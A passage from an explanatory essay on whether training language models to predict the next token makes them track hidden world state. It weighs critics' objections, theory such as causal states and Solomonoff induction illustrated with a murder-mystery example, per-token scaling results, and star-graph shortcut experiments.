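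Sutton is partly right, as the same example shows. An accurate diarist in a place where it rains on 30.5% of days would write "rain" just as often, so the word's frequency alone can't show whether it reflects the climate or the writer's habits. Other evidence in the text, such as a second diary or a record of the river's height, might. Some facts also leave few traces in text because they seem too obvious to state. Bender and Koller give the example of dogs having four legs, which people seldom mention because nearly all dogs do.

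Patel's main disagreement with Sutton was about what comes after pretraining. He sees imitation as a starting point that lets a model get some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on. He pointed out that a language model trained to solve mathematical problems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because one can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience. The Olympiad result is good evidence that pretraining on text can prepare a network to learn from reward when a checker can mark its answers. It is weaker evidence for tasks where the only way to check an answer is to act on it and wait for the outcome.

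Patel and Sutton also argued about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to learning by trial and error. The example supports both sides, because imitation can pass on knowledge that took generations to gather, but a person can also copy a step correctly without knowing why it works.

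In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called imitation learning a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors that follow Sutton's approach.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, makes a related argument about the words "know" and "believe". He considers a model that continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". In his account, the user has really asked which words are likely to follow that phrase in publicly available text. The same goes for a prompt about Frodo Baggins, which the model completes with "the Shire". The model does the same thing in both cases, even though the first answer is true of the real world and the second is true of a novel.

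Shanahan then compares a man called Bob with a simple question-answering program, both of which say that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Unlike the program, Bob means to inform the person who asked, and he could look at a map or ask somebody who knows. Shanahan considers the possibility that training has produced internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, but he replies that, whatever those mechanisms are, the model cannot check its words against anything outside the text.

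A blog comment reproduced in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word* accuses Shanahan of confusing the training process with the trained model, as Alexander later accused others of doing. This is a fair objection to some of what Shanahan wrote. Distinguishing Armstrong from Frodo can also improve prediction, because history books mention only Armstrong. And Laubrock's probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, which conflicts with Shanahan's claim that a model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. He could still answer that such a network tracks what writers treat as true and cannot check whether they are right.

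In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he never meant that language models are only next-token predictors. He was discussing when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more appropriate as developers add abilities to the bare model. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a particular pot is full of water. A system with a camera, a web browser, a way to run code or a robot body can check more of what it says. His objection therefore applies mainly to base models and is weaker for agents that run a program, see that it fails and correct it.

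### Shortcuts and blurry copies

The third objection is that training won't build a world model, even though one would help with prediction. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, makes this argument in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). Training keeps only what helps to predict the next token, so if something easier to learn than a world model predicts well enough, the network will probably learn that instead. He believes language models have memorised a huge number of abstract rules about how symbols behave.

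His example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". It is grammatical, but people reject it because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A system that had never encountered either object could also reject it by using a special grammar rule that allows "the apple is in the fridge" but not the reverse. Given enough text, a network could learn such a rule for every acceptable combination and give the right answers without knowing anything about size.

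Learning a separate rule for every ordered pair of 10,000 nouns would take nearly 100 million rules, and most of those pairs never occur in any text. A network that stored one rough size for each noun would need only 10,000 numbers and could also compare nouns it had never seen together. Spiegel's own principle, that the easier solution wins, would then favour storing sizes. But a few thousand common pairs may account for most of the sentences in which one thing is inside another, and a network could remove most of the loss by learning only those. Which solution is easier depends on the data and the network, so we can't tell from the principle alone whether a world model will form.

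Spiegel also questions the evidence from networks trained on the board game Othello, whose activations reveal the position on the board. He argues that the moves of an Othello game completely determine the position, but no description completely determines the state of the physical world. He adds that some of the rules these networks learn hold for the games in their training data but not for every possible game.

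The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion from the idea of compression. His February 2023 New Yorker essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, compares ChatGPT to a JPEG, an image format that saves space by discarding detail. A program that opens a JPEG estimates the missing detail from what is nearby. Chiang argued that ChatGPT similarly keeps much of the information on the web but not the exact words, and fills the gaps with fluent prose. When it fills a gap wrongly, it produces a hallucination, a confident false statement. Its inability to quote exactly also makes it appear to have learned something, because teachers take a student who puts an idea in his own words to have understood it.

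Chiang concedes to Sutskever's side that the best way to compress a long list of sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, and that a program that understood a text could compress it further. But he doubts that language models have done this. He judged that GPT-3, which had seen many examples of arithmetic, had produced only "a superficial approximation of the real thing". That evidence is now old, and the Olympiad medal suggests that GPT-3's weakness was not a limit on what such networks can learn, although the medal-winning model had also learned from reward.

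The comparison with a JPEG has a further weakness. A JPEG can only give back a worse copy of one picture, while a model of how texts arise can produce new texts. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compares the model to orange juice concentrate instead. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from juice, and generating text adds randomness back.

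Networks cannot keep all of their training text. The largest K2-Horizon model had about 40 tokens for every parameter in its first training stage, far too many to store word for word. It had to compress the text by blurring it, by finding the rules behind it, or by doing each in different places. Chiang's essay and the reply to it describe two ends of this range, but neither measures where a real network falls.

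### The wrong thing to predict

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks developers have chosen the wrong target. In a 2022 position paper, he contrasted "word models" with "world models" and argued that predicting tokens cannot produce the structured representations that planning requires. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, before he left Meta in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." His new company, AMI, is trying to build an alternative. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he still called language models useful and good with sequences of symbols, but not a route to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text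 online.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA network converts its input into a compact internal summary and predicts the summary of what comes next, instead of every word or pixel. The summaries can leave out details that are unpredictable or irrelevant.

For example, suppose a sentence will report either that a meeting took place or that it did not, with equal probability, and that writers have four equally common ways to report each outcome. The exact wording then carries 3 bits of information, 1 for the outcome and 2 for the phrasing. A network that works out what happened reduces its prediction loss by 1 bit, while one that recognises a writer who always uses the same phrase for each outcome reduces it by 2. In this case, token prediction rewards knowing the writer's style more than knowing whether the meeting took place.

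*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* makes this point more generally. Next-token prediction has the mathematical form of a JEPA that learns by matching the beginning of a document to its continuation. Both parts share an author, so the network can be expected to spend some of its capacity on wording and style. Matching different descriptions of the same scene would avoid this. The paper calls this part of its reasoning heuristic. In the meeting example, the two savings also add up, so a network with enough capacity gains by learning both. The argument shows that predicting tokens is an inefficient way to learn about the world, which is a weaker claim than LeCun's.

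Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, a draft opinion paper, rejects the contrast between word models and world models altogether. He defines a world model by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting distribution, and a transition function T that gives the probability of each new state after an action. A language model fits this definition. If V is its vocabulary, its states are all finite sequences of tokens, its actions are the tokens in V, and its transition function adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence:

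T(s, a) = sa

The network supplies the probability of choosing each token. Dubois concludes that language models are a very restricted kind of world model, and that developers can relax the restrictions one at a time. They can train a network to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state. All three can use ordinary text, but a final step, predicting how an outside world will respond to an action, needs a different kind of data. He estimates that about a billion suitable samples exist, compared with some ten trillion tokens of text.

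Dubois's formal argument doesn't show that a language model represents anything beyond text, because any program that adds one word after another fits his definition, even one that picks words at random. He himself notes that the transition is trivial and that all the content lies in how the network chooses tokens. He instead bases his case against LeCun on experiments like those with Othello, which he takes to show that tokens are only the interface and that a model of the world can exist in the activations behind it. This answers the claim that a system that predicts tokens can represent only tokens.

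It does not answer the claim about planning. Dubois points to models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, which he says lets them plan further ahead. His examples, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, learned much of this through reinforcement learning, so they are evidence about pretraining combined with post-training. He also agrees with LeCun's main point, that current language models cannot plan using a model of how the world responds to actions. They disagree about whether developers should reach that ability by improving language models step by step or by starting again.

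### Where the objections land

Few of these critics deny that the best possible prediction of text requires tracking hidden state. Sutton comes closest to denying it, and his argument is weakest where what people write depends on what happened. Chiang accepts a version of the claim. Even the octopus story suggests it. The octopus fails to help A with the bear because it gives an answer that B would not have given, whereas a perfect predictor of B would have known what to do.

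The claim that training finds such a solution faces more opposition. Bender and Koller say that no amount of text is enough, Spiegel and Chiang say that networks will learn something simpler, and the example of the meeting gives one reason why they might. All of these objections except Bender and Koller's depend on what real networks learn, so experiments can test them.

The remaining objections concern general intelligence. Sutton demands goals and experience, Shanahan a way to check one's words, and LeCun planning. These objections would stand even if a network tracked hidden state perfectly. They are strongest against the strict claim that a base model could reach general intelligence by prediction alone. Post-training gives a model goals of a sort, and tools give it some means of checking, but neither makes a released model keep learning from what happens to it. Spiegel holds that general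 intelligence must also include physical work, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. A system that couldn't do such work could still do every intellectual task as well as a capable person.

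## What the best possible predictor has to track

An ideal predictor of text has unlimited memory and computing power and gives every token exactly the right probability. Mathematical results support a version of the claim that such a predictor must track hidden state, but they also allow it to ignore much of what people would call the world.

### Averaging over the suspects

Suppose a hidden state z affects a text. An ideal predictor that doesn't know z has to average over its possible values:

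P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) = Σ_z bₜ(z) × P(xₜ₊₁ | z, x₁…xₜ)

Here x₁…xₜ is the text so far, and bₜ(z) is the probability of z given that text. Together, the numbers bₜ(z) make up the belief state. The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so it holds for any text and any hidden variable. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, pairs it with the rule for updating the belief state when a new token arrives:

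bₜ(z) ∝ bₜ₋₁(z) × P(xₜ | z, x₁…xₜ₋₁)

The predictor multiplies the probability of each hidden state by the probability of the new token given that state, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

A murder mystery illustrates the arithmetic. At the start, a gardener, a doctor and a cousin are equally likely to be guilty. The second chapter mentions mud on the study carpet, and a later one a missing bottle of sedative. The table gives the probability of each clue for each possible culprit, assuming the two clues are independent once the culprit is fixed.

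| | Gardener | Doctor | Cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the mud if this person did it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Belief after the mud | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the missing sedative if this person did it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Belief after both clues | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The detective names the doctor on the last page. The ideal predictor gave that name a probability of 0.53, so its loss is 0.91 bits. A predictor that ignored the clues would have a loss of 1.58 bits.

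Updating lowers the ideal predictor's loss on average, but not every time. If the detective had named the doctor straight after the mud, the loss would have been 2.32 bits, because the mud pointed to the wrong person. Across many novels with the same two clues, the doctor would be guilty 53% of the time, and the average loss on the name would be about 1.27 bits.

The averaging formula determines an ideal predictor's probabilities, but not how the predictor computes them. A table with a row for every combination of clues would also give the doctor 0.53. With 20 clues, each present or absent, that table would need more than a million rows. A predictor that keeps a belief state needs 60 likelihoods, three for each clue, and has to store only two probabilities as it reads, since the third follows from them. The belief state therefore takes far less memory, but an ideal predictor with unlimited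 memory could use either method.

On the last page, an ideal predictor's probabilities are the belief about the culprit, however it computes them. More generally, each hidden state gives the rest of the text its own probability distribution. If none of these distributions is a weighted sum of the others, one can recover the exact belief state from the predictions. The mathematics therefore supports this version of the claim: an ideal predictor must carry all the information that the text so far gives about any hidden fact that later text would reveal.

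### How much of the past a predictor needs

The mystery began with a list of possible hidden states. In the late 1980s the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young developed an approach that needs no such list. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), it grew out of methods for finding chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids. It starts from the observations alone and puts two pasts in the same group if they imply the same distribution over futures:

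x ~ x′ if P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

Crutchfield and his colleagues call these groups causal states. The name can mislead, because a causal state is a set of possible pasts and need not cause anything.

Suppose a hotel has a passage with a door at each end. Every minute the porter writes "door" if either door opened and "quiet" if neither did. When the passage is empty, there is a 50% chance each minute that somebody enters, and they always leave by the other door a minute later. The porter never records whether anybody is in the passage, but the next entry depends on it. If the passage is empty, the next entry is equally likely to be "door" or "quiet", but if somebody is inside, it is certain to be "door".

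Once the log contains a "quiet", every past falls into one of two causal states, depending on whether the number of "door" entries since the last "quiet" is even or odd. A predictor that tracks this has an average loss of 0.67 bits per entry. One that uses only how often each word occurs has a loss of 0.92 bits, and one that also uses the previous entry has a loss of 0.87. No fixed number of recent entries is always enough to determine the state, because a run of "door" entries can be longer than that.

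Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the causal states are the minimal sufficient statistic for prediction. "Sufficient" means that they predict the future as well as the whole past does, and "minimal" means that no equally good summary stores less information. Sufficiency follows from the definition, since all the pasts in a causal state imply the same futures and it does not matter which of them occurred. The states are minimal because any other summary that predicts as well must also keep pasts with different futures apart. If it merged two of them, it would have to make the same prediction for both. Such a summary can at most subdivide the causal states, so knowing it is enough to work out the causal state, and it must store at least as much information.

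A predictor can also update its causal state without rereading the text. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. The porter's predictor needs to remember only "even" or "odd", switching between them at each "door". The states and the probabilities of moving between them form the process's ε-machine.

*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* calls the ε-machine a process's "effective theory" and compares it to equations of motion. For text, this is a theory of how words follow one another. In the hotel example, that theory happens to match the facts, since an odd count means somebody is in the passage. The theorem shows that a system with access only to the words may have to keep a record that matches an unstated fact about the building. A follower of Bender and Koller could still insist that the predictor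 has learned about the word "door" and nothing about doors, and the theorem does not settle that dispute.

The theorem is about minimising stored information, which is not the main constraint on a real network. A language model can usually process the whole text again at every step, and its designers worry more about computing time and the number of parameters. Nobody has listed the causal states of English either, and there must be an enormous number of them. Researchers have therefore looked for causal states in networks trained on small artificial processes, where they can calculate the states in advance.

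### Predicting an unknown source

In both examples, the predictor started with the rule for how the text depended on the hidden state. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff asked how a predictor should start with no information about the source. He proposed averaging over every computer program that might have produced the text, giving shorter programs more weight.

To construct this average, as Chedid explains, one imagines feeding a general-purpose computer a stream of random bits. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the text x:

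M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|)

The sum covers each input p that is just long enough to make the computer print x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves an input's weight. To predict what comes after x, the predictor divides M(xy), the weight of x followed by y, by M(x), the weight of x alone.

Now let μ be the true source, and assume only that some program can calculate its probabilities. Then there is a constant c, the same for every text, such that M(x) is at least c × μ(x). Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on total loss:

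total loss of M − total loss of μ ≤ log₂(1/c)

The right-hand side is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates μ. Solomonoff's predictor therefore does almost as well as one given μ from the start, and its total disadvantage stays below a fixed limit however long the text becomes.

The example of the three suspects shows where such a limit comes from. A reader who knew from the start that the doctor did it would give the two clues and the name a joint probability of 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.24. The predictor that started with three equally likely suspects gives them 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.08. That is a third as much, so its total loss is greater by log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. More clues would change when the predictor incurs this extra loss, but the extra loss could never add up to more than 1.58 bits. In Solomonoff's version, the starting weight depends on the length of a program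 instead of the number of suspects.

If the shortest program for the source were a million bits long, Solomonoff's predictor would have an average disadvantage of at most about a millionth of a bit per token over a trillion tokens. But the bound does not limit which tokens the errors fall on. A total of a million bits allows 3 extra bits of loss on the culprit's name in each of more than 300,000 novels.

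Nobody can build this predictor, because calculating M(x) would require knowing every input that eventually makes the computer print x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything and others run forever, and there is no general method for telling which are which. A computer can keep running programs and adding up the weights of those that print x, which gives increasingly accurate lower bounds on M(x), but there is no general way to determine how close those bounds are.

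The theorem also concerns only the loss. Every program that prints the right text counts towards the average, whether or not any part of it corresponds to the events described. If the shortest way to generate people's writing is to simulate people and their surroundings, Solomonoff's predictor will give such simulations a lot of weight. This is close to what Sutskever meant about compression, but the theorem doesn't prove that simulation is the shortest way, which is a claim about the world.

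### Facts that leave no trace in the text

Some differences between worlds make no difference to what anybody writes. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if they give the same next-token probabilities after every possible text. He then works out exactly what a predictor loses by treating two states as one. Let W be the state of the world, C the text so far, Y the next token, and X a code that a system assigns to the state, possibly giving several states the same code. The lowest loss a predictor can reach using this code is

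H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if the predictor knew the exact state of the world. The second is the extra loss from merging states. It measures how much knowing the exact state would reduce the predictor's uncertainty about the next token when it already has the text and the code. Merging adds no loss if and only if the merged states give the same next-token probabilities in every context that training contains.

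For example, suppose the doctor in the mystery is equally likely to be left-handed or right-handed. If one word in the novel depends on the doctor's handedness, a predictor that merges the two possibilities has an average extra loss of 1 bit on that word. If no word depends on it, the extra loss is zero, and the simplest ideal code leaves it out. Dalla Riva proves that, in general, the simplest code with no extra loss keeps every distinction that affects the training text and no others.

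He checked the formula on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating the language of the text as the state of the world. The measured extra loss matched the formula exactly. The match confirms the calculation but is not evidence about large language models, because the formula is an identity and has to hold. The system in the formula also has direct access to the state of the world, whereas a language model has to infer it from the text. In the mystery, for example, a predictor that knew the state would have no loss on the culprit's name.

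Dalla Riva adds that a creature with eyes and hands may be able to distinguish states that no text can separate. His result also depends on the training text. If a distinction that never mattered there matters later, a predictor that was ideal in training will no longer be ideal.

Different worlds can also produce the same text, as with the two diarists who write "rain" equally often, one because the climate is wetter and the other out of carelessness. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) encounter a mathematical version of this problem in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*. In their model of text, the probability of each word depends on two unknown functions, one for the habits of the language and one for the context of the document. They note that different pairs of functions can produce exactly the same probabilities. When they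 do, no amount of text can show which pair is the true one.

Kong and colleagues also describe two ways to explain why a story set in a bar is likely to mention beer several sentences later. The word "bar" might keep affecting the words that follow it, or the document might have a hidden context, "friends in a bar", that affects all of them. Both explanations can give the same probabilities, so an ideal predictor does not have to represent the hidden context.

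A wrong model can make good predictions. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, recall that Ptolemy's Earth-centred system accurately predicted what people saw in the sky but implied that the Moon was twice as close at some times as at others. An astronomer could have exposed the error by measuring how large the Moon looked. Similarly, text on a new subject may distinguish two possible worlds that earlier text could not. The identifiability problem is permanent only if no possible text would distinguish them.

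### The author behind the murder

In a detective novel, the murderer is fictional, and the author chooses who it is and which clues to reveal when. An ideal predictor therefore has to track the author's plan, which is the hidden state behind the text, and estimate how likely an author is to make each choice.

Suppose that in this author's books an outsider such as the gardener is guilty only one time in ten, while the doctor and the cousin are equally likely. With starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 and the same two clues, the doctor's probability rises from 0.53 to 0.77, and the loss on the name falls from 0.91 to 0.37 bits. This improvement comes entirely from learning the author's habits, since the predictor has learned nothing new about mud or sedatives.

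The likelihoods also depend on the kind of text. Mud on the carpet at a real crime scene is evidence against the gardener, but in the second chapter of a novel it may be evidence in his favour, because novelists like to plant false trails early. A predictor with the right probabilities for novels would weigh the same clue differently in a police report, provided it could tell the two kinds of text apart.

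Predicting authors well can take a lot of understanding, since an author who wants to surprise readers has to anticipate how they will reason. But correctly naming the culprit on the last page of a detective novel shows less understanding than Sutskever's example suggests, because an ideal predictor uses every cue that helps, including how much space each character gets and which endings publishers like. Cues that come from reasoning about the crime count only to the extent that they improve the prediction.

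### Ideal and wrong

The predictor in the mystery gave the doctor a probability of only 0.53, although the doctor was certainly guilty in the story. This was not a mistake, because the text did not contain enough information to identify the culprit. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, examines what happens when a text leaves out the circumstances in which it was written. He distinguishes between the next-token probabilities given both the text and its circumstances, those given the text alone, and those that a trained model produces. He then assumes that the model's probabilities exactly match those given the text alone, so any remaining fault cannot come from poor training.

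His example is a source that prints 0s and 1s in one of two ways. Either it alternates strictly, or it flips a fair coin for each symbol. The predictor sees the symbols but not which method is in use. If π is its probability that the source is alternating, then the probability it gives to a change of symbol is

½ × (1 + π)

Corielli lets the source switch between methods from time to time. Suppose for simplicity that it never switches and that both methods are equally likely at the start. The symbols 0 1 0 1 0 contain four changes in a row. An alternating source always produces such a run, whereas a coin does so one time in 16. After these symbols, the probability of alternation, π, is therefore 16/17, or about 0.94, and the predictor gives a fifth change a probability of about 0.97.

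If the source is flipping a coin, the correct probability is 0.5. The predictor's probabilities imply only 0.19 bits of uncertainty when the true uncertainty is 1 bit, and its average loss on the next symbol is about 2.6 bits. Corielli calls this confidence "false authority". The phrase is a little harsh, because in 16 out of 17 such cases the source really is alternating and the confidence is justified. Still, a predictor can be ideal with respect to the text and badly wrong about a particular case. A larger network trained in the same way would make the same error.

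Raising the temperature, which evens out a model's probabilities when it generates text, does not solve this problem. It makes the predictor less confident in every case, including those where the source really is alternating, and does not help it distinguish those cases from the others.

Outside evidence, such as a retrieved document, the output of a tool or a person's check, can help. Corielli models it as a signal that identifies the current method correctly with probability γ. A signal that contradicts the text changes which method the predictor considers more likely only if γ is greater than π. In the example, a signal that was right 90% of the time and indicated a coin would still leave alternation with a probability of 0.64. One that was right 99% of the time would reduce it to 0.14, and only a perfect signal would reduce it to zero. The model must also have learned to treat the signal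 as evidence, which Corielli lists as a separate assumption. His analysis makes Shanahan's complaint about models that cannot check their words more precise, and shows that access to a source helps only if the source is reliable enough.

### When the inference has to happen

When the next word is the culprit's name, an ideal predictor's probabilities must reflect everything the preceding text implies about the culprit. The theorems don't require a network to have computed any of this before that point.

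Teoh and colleagues define a belief state as any summary of the text so far that predicts the whole future as well as the text itself does, which is broader than a distribution over suspects. They point out that a network can give every next token exactly the right probability without having such a summary in its activations at each position. This is possible because attention lets a transformer, the usual type of language model, look back at earlier tokens whenever it makes a prediction. In the middle of the mystery, the likely next word after "the bottle of sedative was" is "missing" or "empty", and neither the mud nor the list of suspects helps much in predicting it. The network can wait until it reaches "that person's name is" to look up all the clues and combine them.

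To rule this out, Teoh and colleagues add a second requirement to next-token prediction. The activations at each position, together with the next token, must be enough to predict the activations at the following position. They prove that a network that meets both requirements perfectly has a belief state at every position. Starting from the activations at one position, one could predict a token, then the next activations, then another token, and so on to the end of the text, so those activations must already contain everything needed to predict the rest. Ordinary language-model training requires only next-token prediction.

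If a probe cannot find the culprit in a model's activations halfway through a novel, the model may still be able to name the culprit at the end. The probe's failure would show only that the network had not yet computed the answer where the researchers looked.

A network can put off an inference and still make it later, and it can learn long-range structure even though it predicts one token at a time. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that training on next-token prediction can capture structure that spans long stretches of text. The model size needed for a window of k tokens grows only polynomially in k. This answers the objection that the task is too local to produce coherent documents. The result concerns the text a model produces, so it is compatible with Teoh and colleagues' point about what the activations hold at a given position.

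### Nearly ideal predictors

All the theorems about what a predictor must track apply to an exactly ideal predictor. A predictor with only slightly higher loss can completely fail to make an inference that the ideal one makes.

Suppose a predictor is ideal on every word of a mystery novel except the culprit's name, where it ignores the clues and gives each of three suspects a probability of one third. Its loss on the name is 1.58 bits. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, this adds less than 0.00002 bits to the average loss per token, even compared with a predictor that is certain of the right name. The average loss used in training therefore barely distinguishes a predictor that can identify the culprit from one that can't.

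According to Dalla Riva's analysis, a predictor under pressure to keep its code simple will first give up the distinctions that reduce the loss least. These either seldom affect the text or change the probabilities only slightly when they do. For example, a murderer's identity, however important to the plot, affects very few words in a novel, while the language the novel is written in affects nearly all of them.

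## Whether training rewards the inference enough to produce it

Training moves a network's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, so an inference that barely lowers it has little influence on what the network learns. For example, correctly naming the murderer in a long novel barely changes the average loss over the whole text.

Teoh and colleagues trained a standard network with 1.3 billion parameters as a baseline, and its average loss on educational web pages was about 3.4 bits per token. At that rate, the total loss on a novel of 100,000 tokens would be 340,000 bits. Knowing which of six equally likely suspects is guilty would reduce that total by about 2.6 bits, or one part in 130,000. These figures are only illustrative, because novels differ from web pages and larger models have a lower loss. At an assumed 2.5 bits per token, the reduction would be about one part in 100,000.

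For comparison, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to a network's design that lowered its loss on the same kind of text by about 0.1 bits per token. Over a whole novel, that would save roughly 10,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times the saving on the culprit's name.

### Where else the inference lowers the loss

The culprit's identity affects many words besides the name on the last page, because guilt changes how a character answers questions, where she says she was and what she avoids mentioning. Suppose it affects 1,000 choices between two words, each time raising the chance of one word from 50% to 60%. A network that has inferred the culprit then has an average loss of 0.971 bits per choice instead of 1 bit. This saves about 29 bits in total, eleven times the saving on the name.

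But a reader could solve the case by combining a couple of hundred of these hints, and mystery writers try to prevent that. The reply therefore works better for unstated facts that authors have no reason to conceal, such as who is in the room, what each person knows and what mood they are in. These facts affect words on nearly every page.

Unlike memorising one culprit, a method for comparing alibis helps with the next novel, and it may also help with court reports or descriptions of software faults. Adding more novels to the training data therefore affects which solutions work, even though it doesn't increase the culprit's share of the loss, since each novel brings its own 340,000 bits. Famous plots are an exception, because they appear in the data many times and a network can memorise them.

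Because a transformer looks back at earlier tokens when it makes a prediction, an error in predicting the name on the last page can, in principle, change how it processes the mud on the carpet in chapter two. Monea and colleagues split the training signal at each token into two parts, one from the loss on the next token and one from the losses on all the tokens after that. The last page can only affect how the network processes chapter two if both passages are in the stretch of text that it trains on at once. Monea and colleagues used stretches of 4,096 tokens, about 4% of a 100,000-token novel.

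### The loss that remains

A further reply is that a network can lower its loss a great deal early in training by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, but once it has learned them, any further improvement has to come from harder patterns. This reasoning led Branwen to expect that larger networks would keep gaining abilities. It also means that if a network could lower its loss by only another 0.1 bits per token, the culprit's name would account for about one part in 4,000 of that remaining improvement, compared with one part in 130,000 of the total loss.

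Researchers describe the fall in average loss L with a scaling law:

L(a) = k × a^(−α) + E

Here a is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, E is the loss that no increase in a removes, and k and α are constants fitted to measurements. The curve is smooth, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found that the losses on individual tokens are not. They carried out more than 110 training runs on Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and tracked the loss on each token in a fixed test set. A typical token's loss stayed level, dropped over a short period and levelled off again:

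ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_end + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

In this formula, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, τ is the point at which the network learns the token, Δ is the size of the drop and λ measures how sudden it is. The drops had similar shapes and differed mainly in their timing. A given token's loss dropped at about the same time in runs with different random starting points, so the timing depends mostly on the text. Networks learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later. Wang and colleagues used these learning times and one shared shape for the drop to closely reconstruct how fast the average loss fell.

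Their results support part of the argument. Tokens that a network learned early contribute almost nothing to later improvement, so late in training the loss falls because the network is learning new ones. But a token learned late may not require an inference. Wang and colleagues report that learning times fit familiar measures of difficulty, including how common a token is and how distant the words it depends on are. A rare surname could be learned late simply because it is rare. Some tokens in their test set were still unlearned at the end of training, and we cannot tell from the loss alone whether each was unpredictable or the network had missed a pattern.

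Another experiment increased the share of training texts containing many tokens that a small model was about to learn. The model's loss on ordinary test text then fell 11% faster. This suggests that models learn hard patterns slowly partly because those patterns make up a small share of ordinary data.

The argument also assumes that when only a hard pattern is left, training will find it. An experiment with star-shaped graphs tests this assumption.

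### A task where one token needs a plan

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced the experiment in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. In a star-shaped graph, several separate paths lead out from a central point. The network receives a shuffled list of links, a start and a goal, and has to write out the path from one to the other. For example, the list might be

31→7, 5→40, 12→31, 18→22, 5→12, 40→18

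with 5 as the start and 7 as the goal. The problem is easy to solve backwards. Only one link leads to 7, and it comes from 31. Only one leads to 31, from 12, and only one leads to 12, from 5. The answer is 5, 12, 31, 7.

In standard training, the network predicts each token of an answer given the correct tokens before it, a procedure known as teacher forcing. When it has to predict 31, it has already been given "5, 12" and only needs to find the link that starts at 12. It can predict the 7 in the same way, and neither prediction requires it to use the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from his trainer.

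The shortcut does not work for the first step, because 5 leads to both 12 and 40. To choose between them, the network has to trace the path back from the goal, and a single mistake makes the answer arbitrary, so a nearly correct method earns no reward. If there were ten possible operations for each of five backward steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and only one would reliably lower the loss. The later nodes could have helped the network learn the operations one at a time, but the shortcut already predicts them, so they no longer provide a useful signal.

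Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a network of a different design. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large wrote the whole path correctly. Path lengths include the start.

| Graph | Standard training | Dummy tokens instead of the true path | Path written backwards |
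|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With standard training, GPT-2 Large and the other two networks did no better than picking a path at random. To check that the networks were using the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first step. On all but the 20-path graphs, the networks followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

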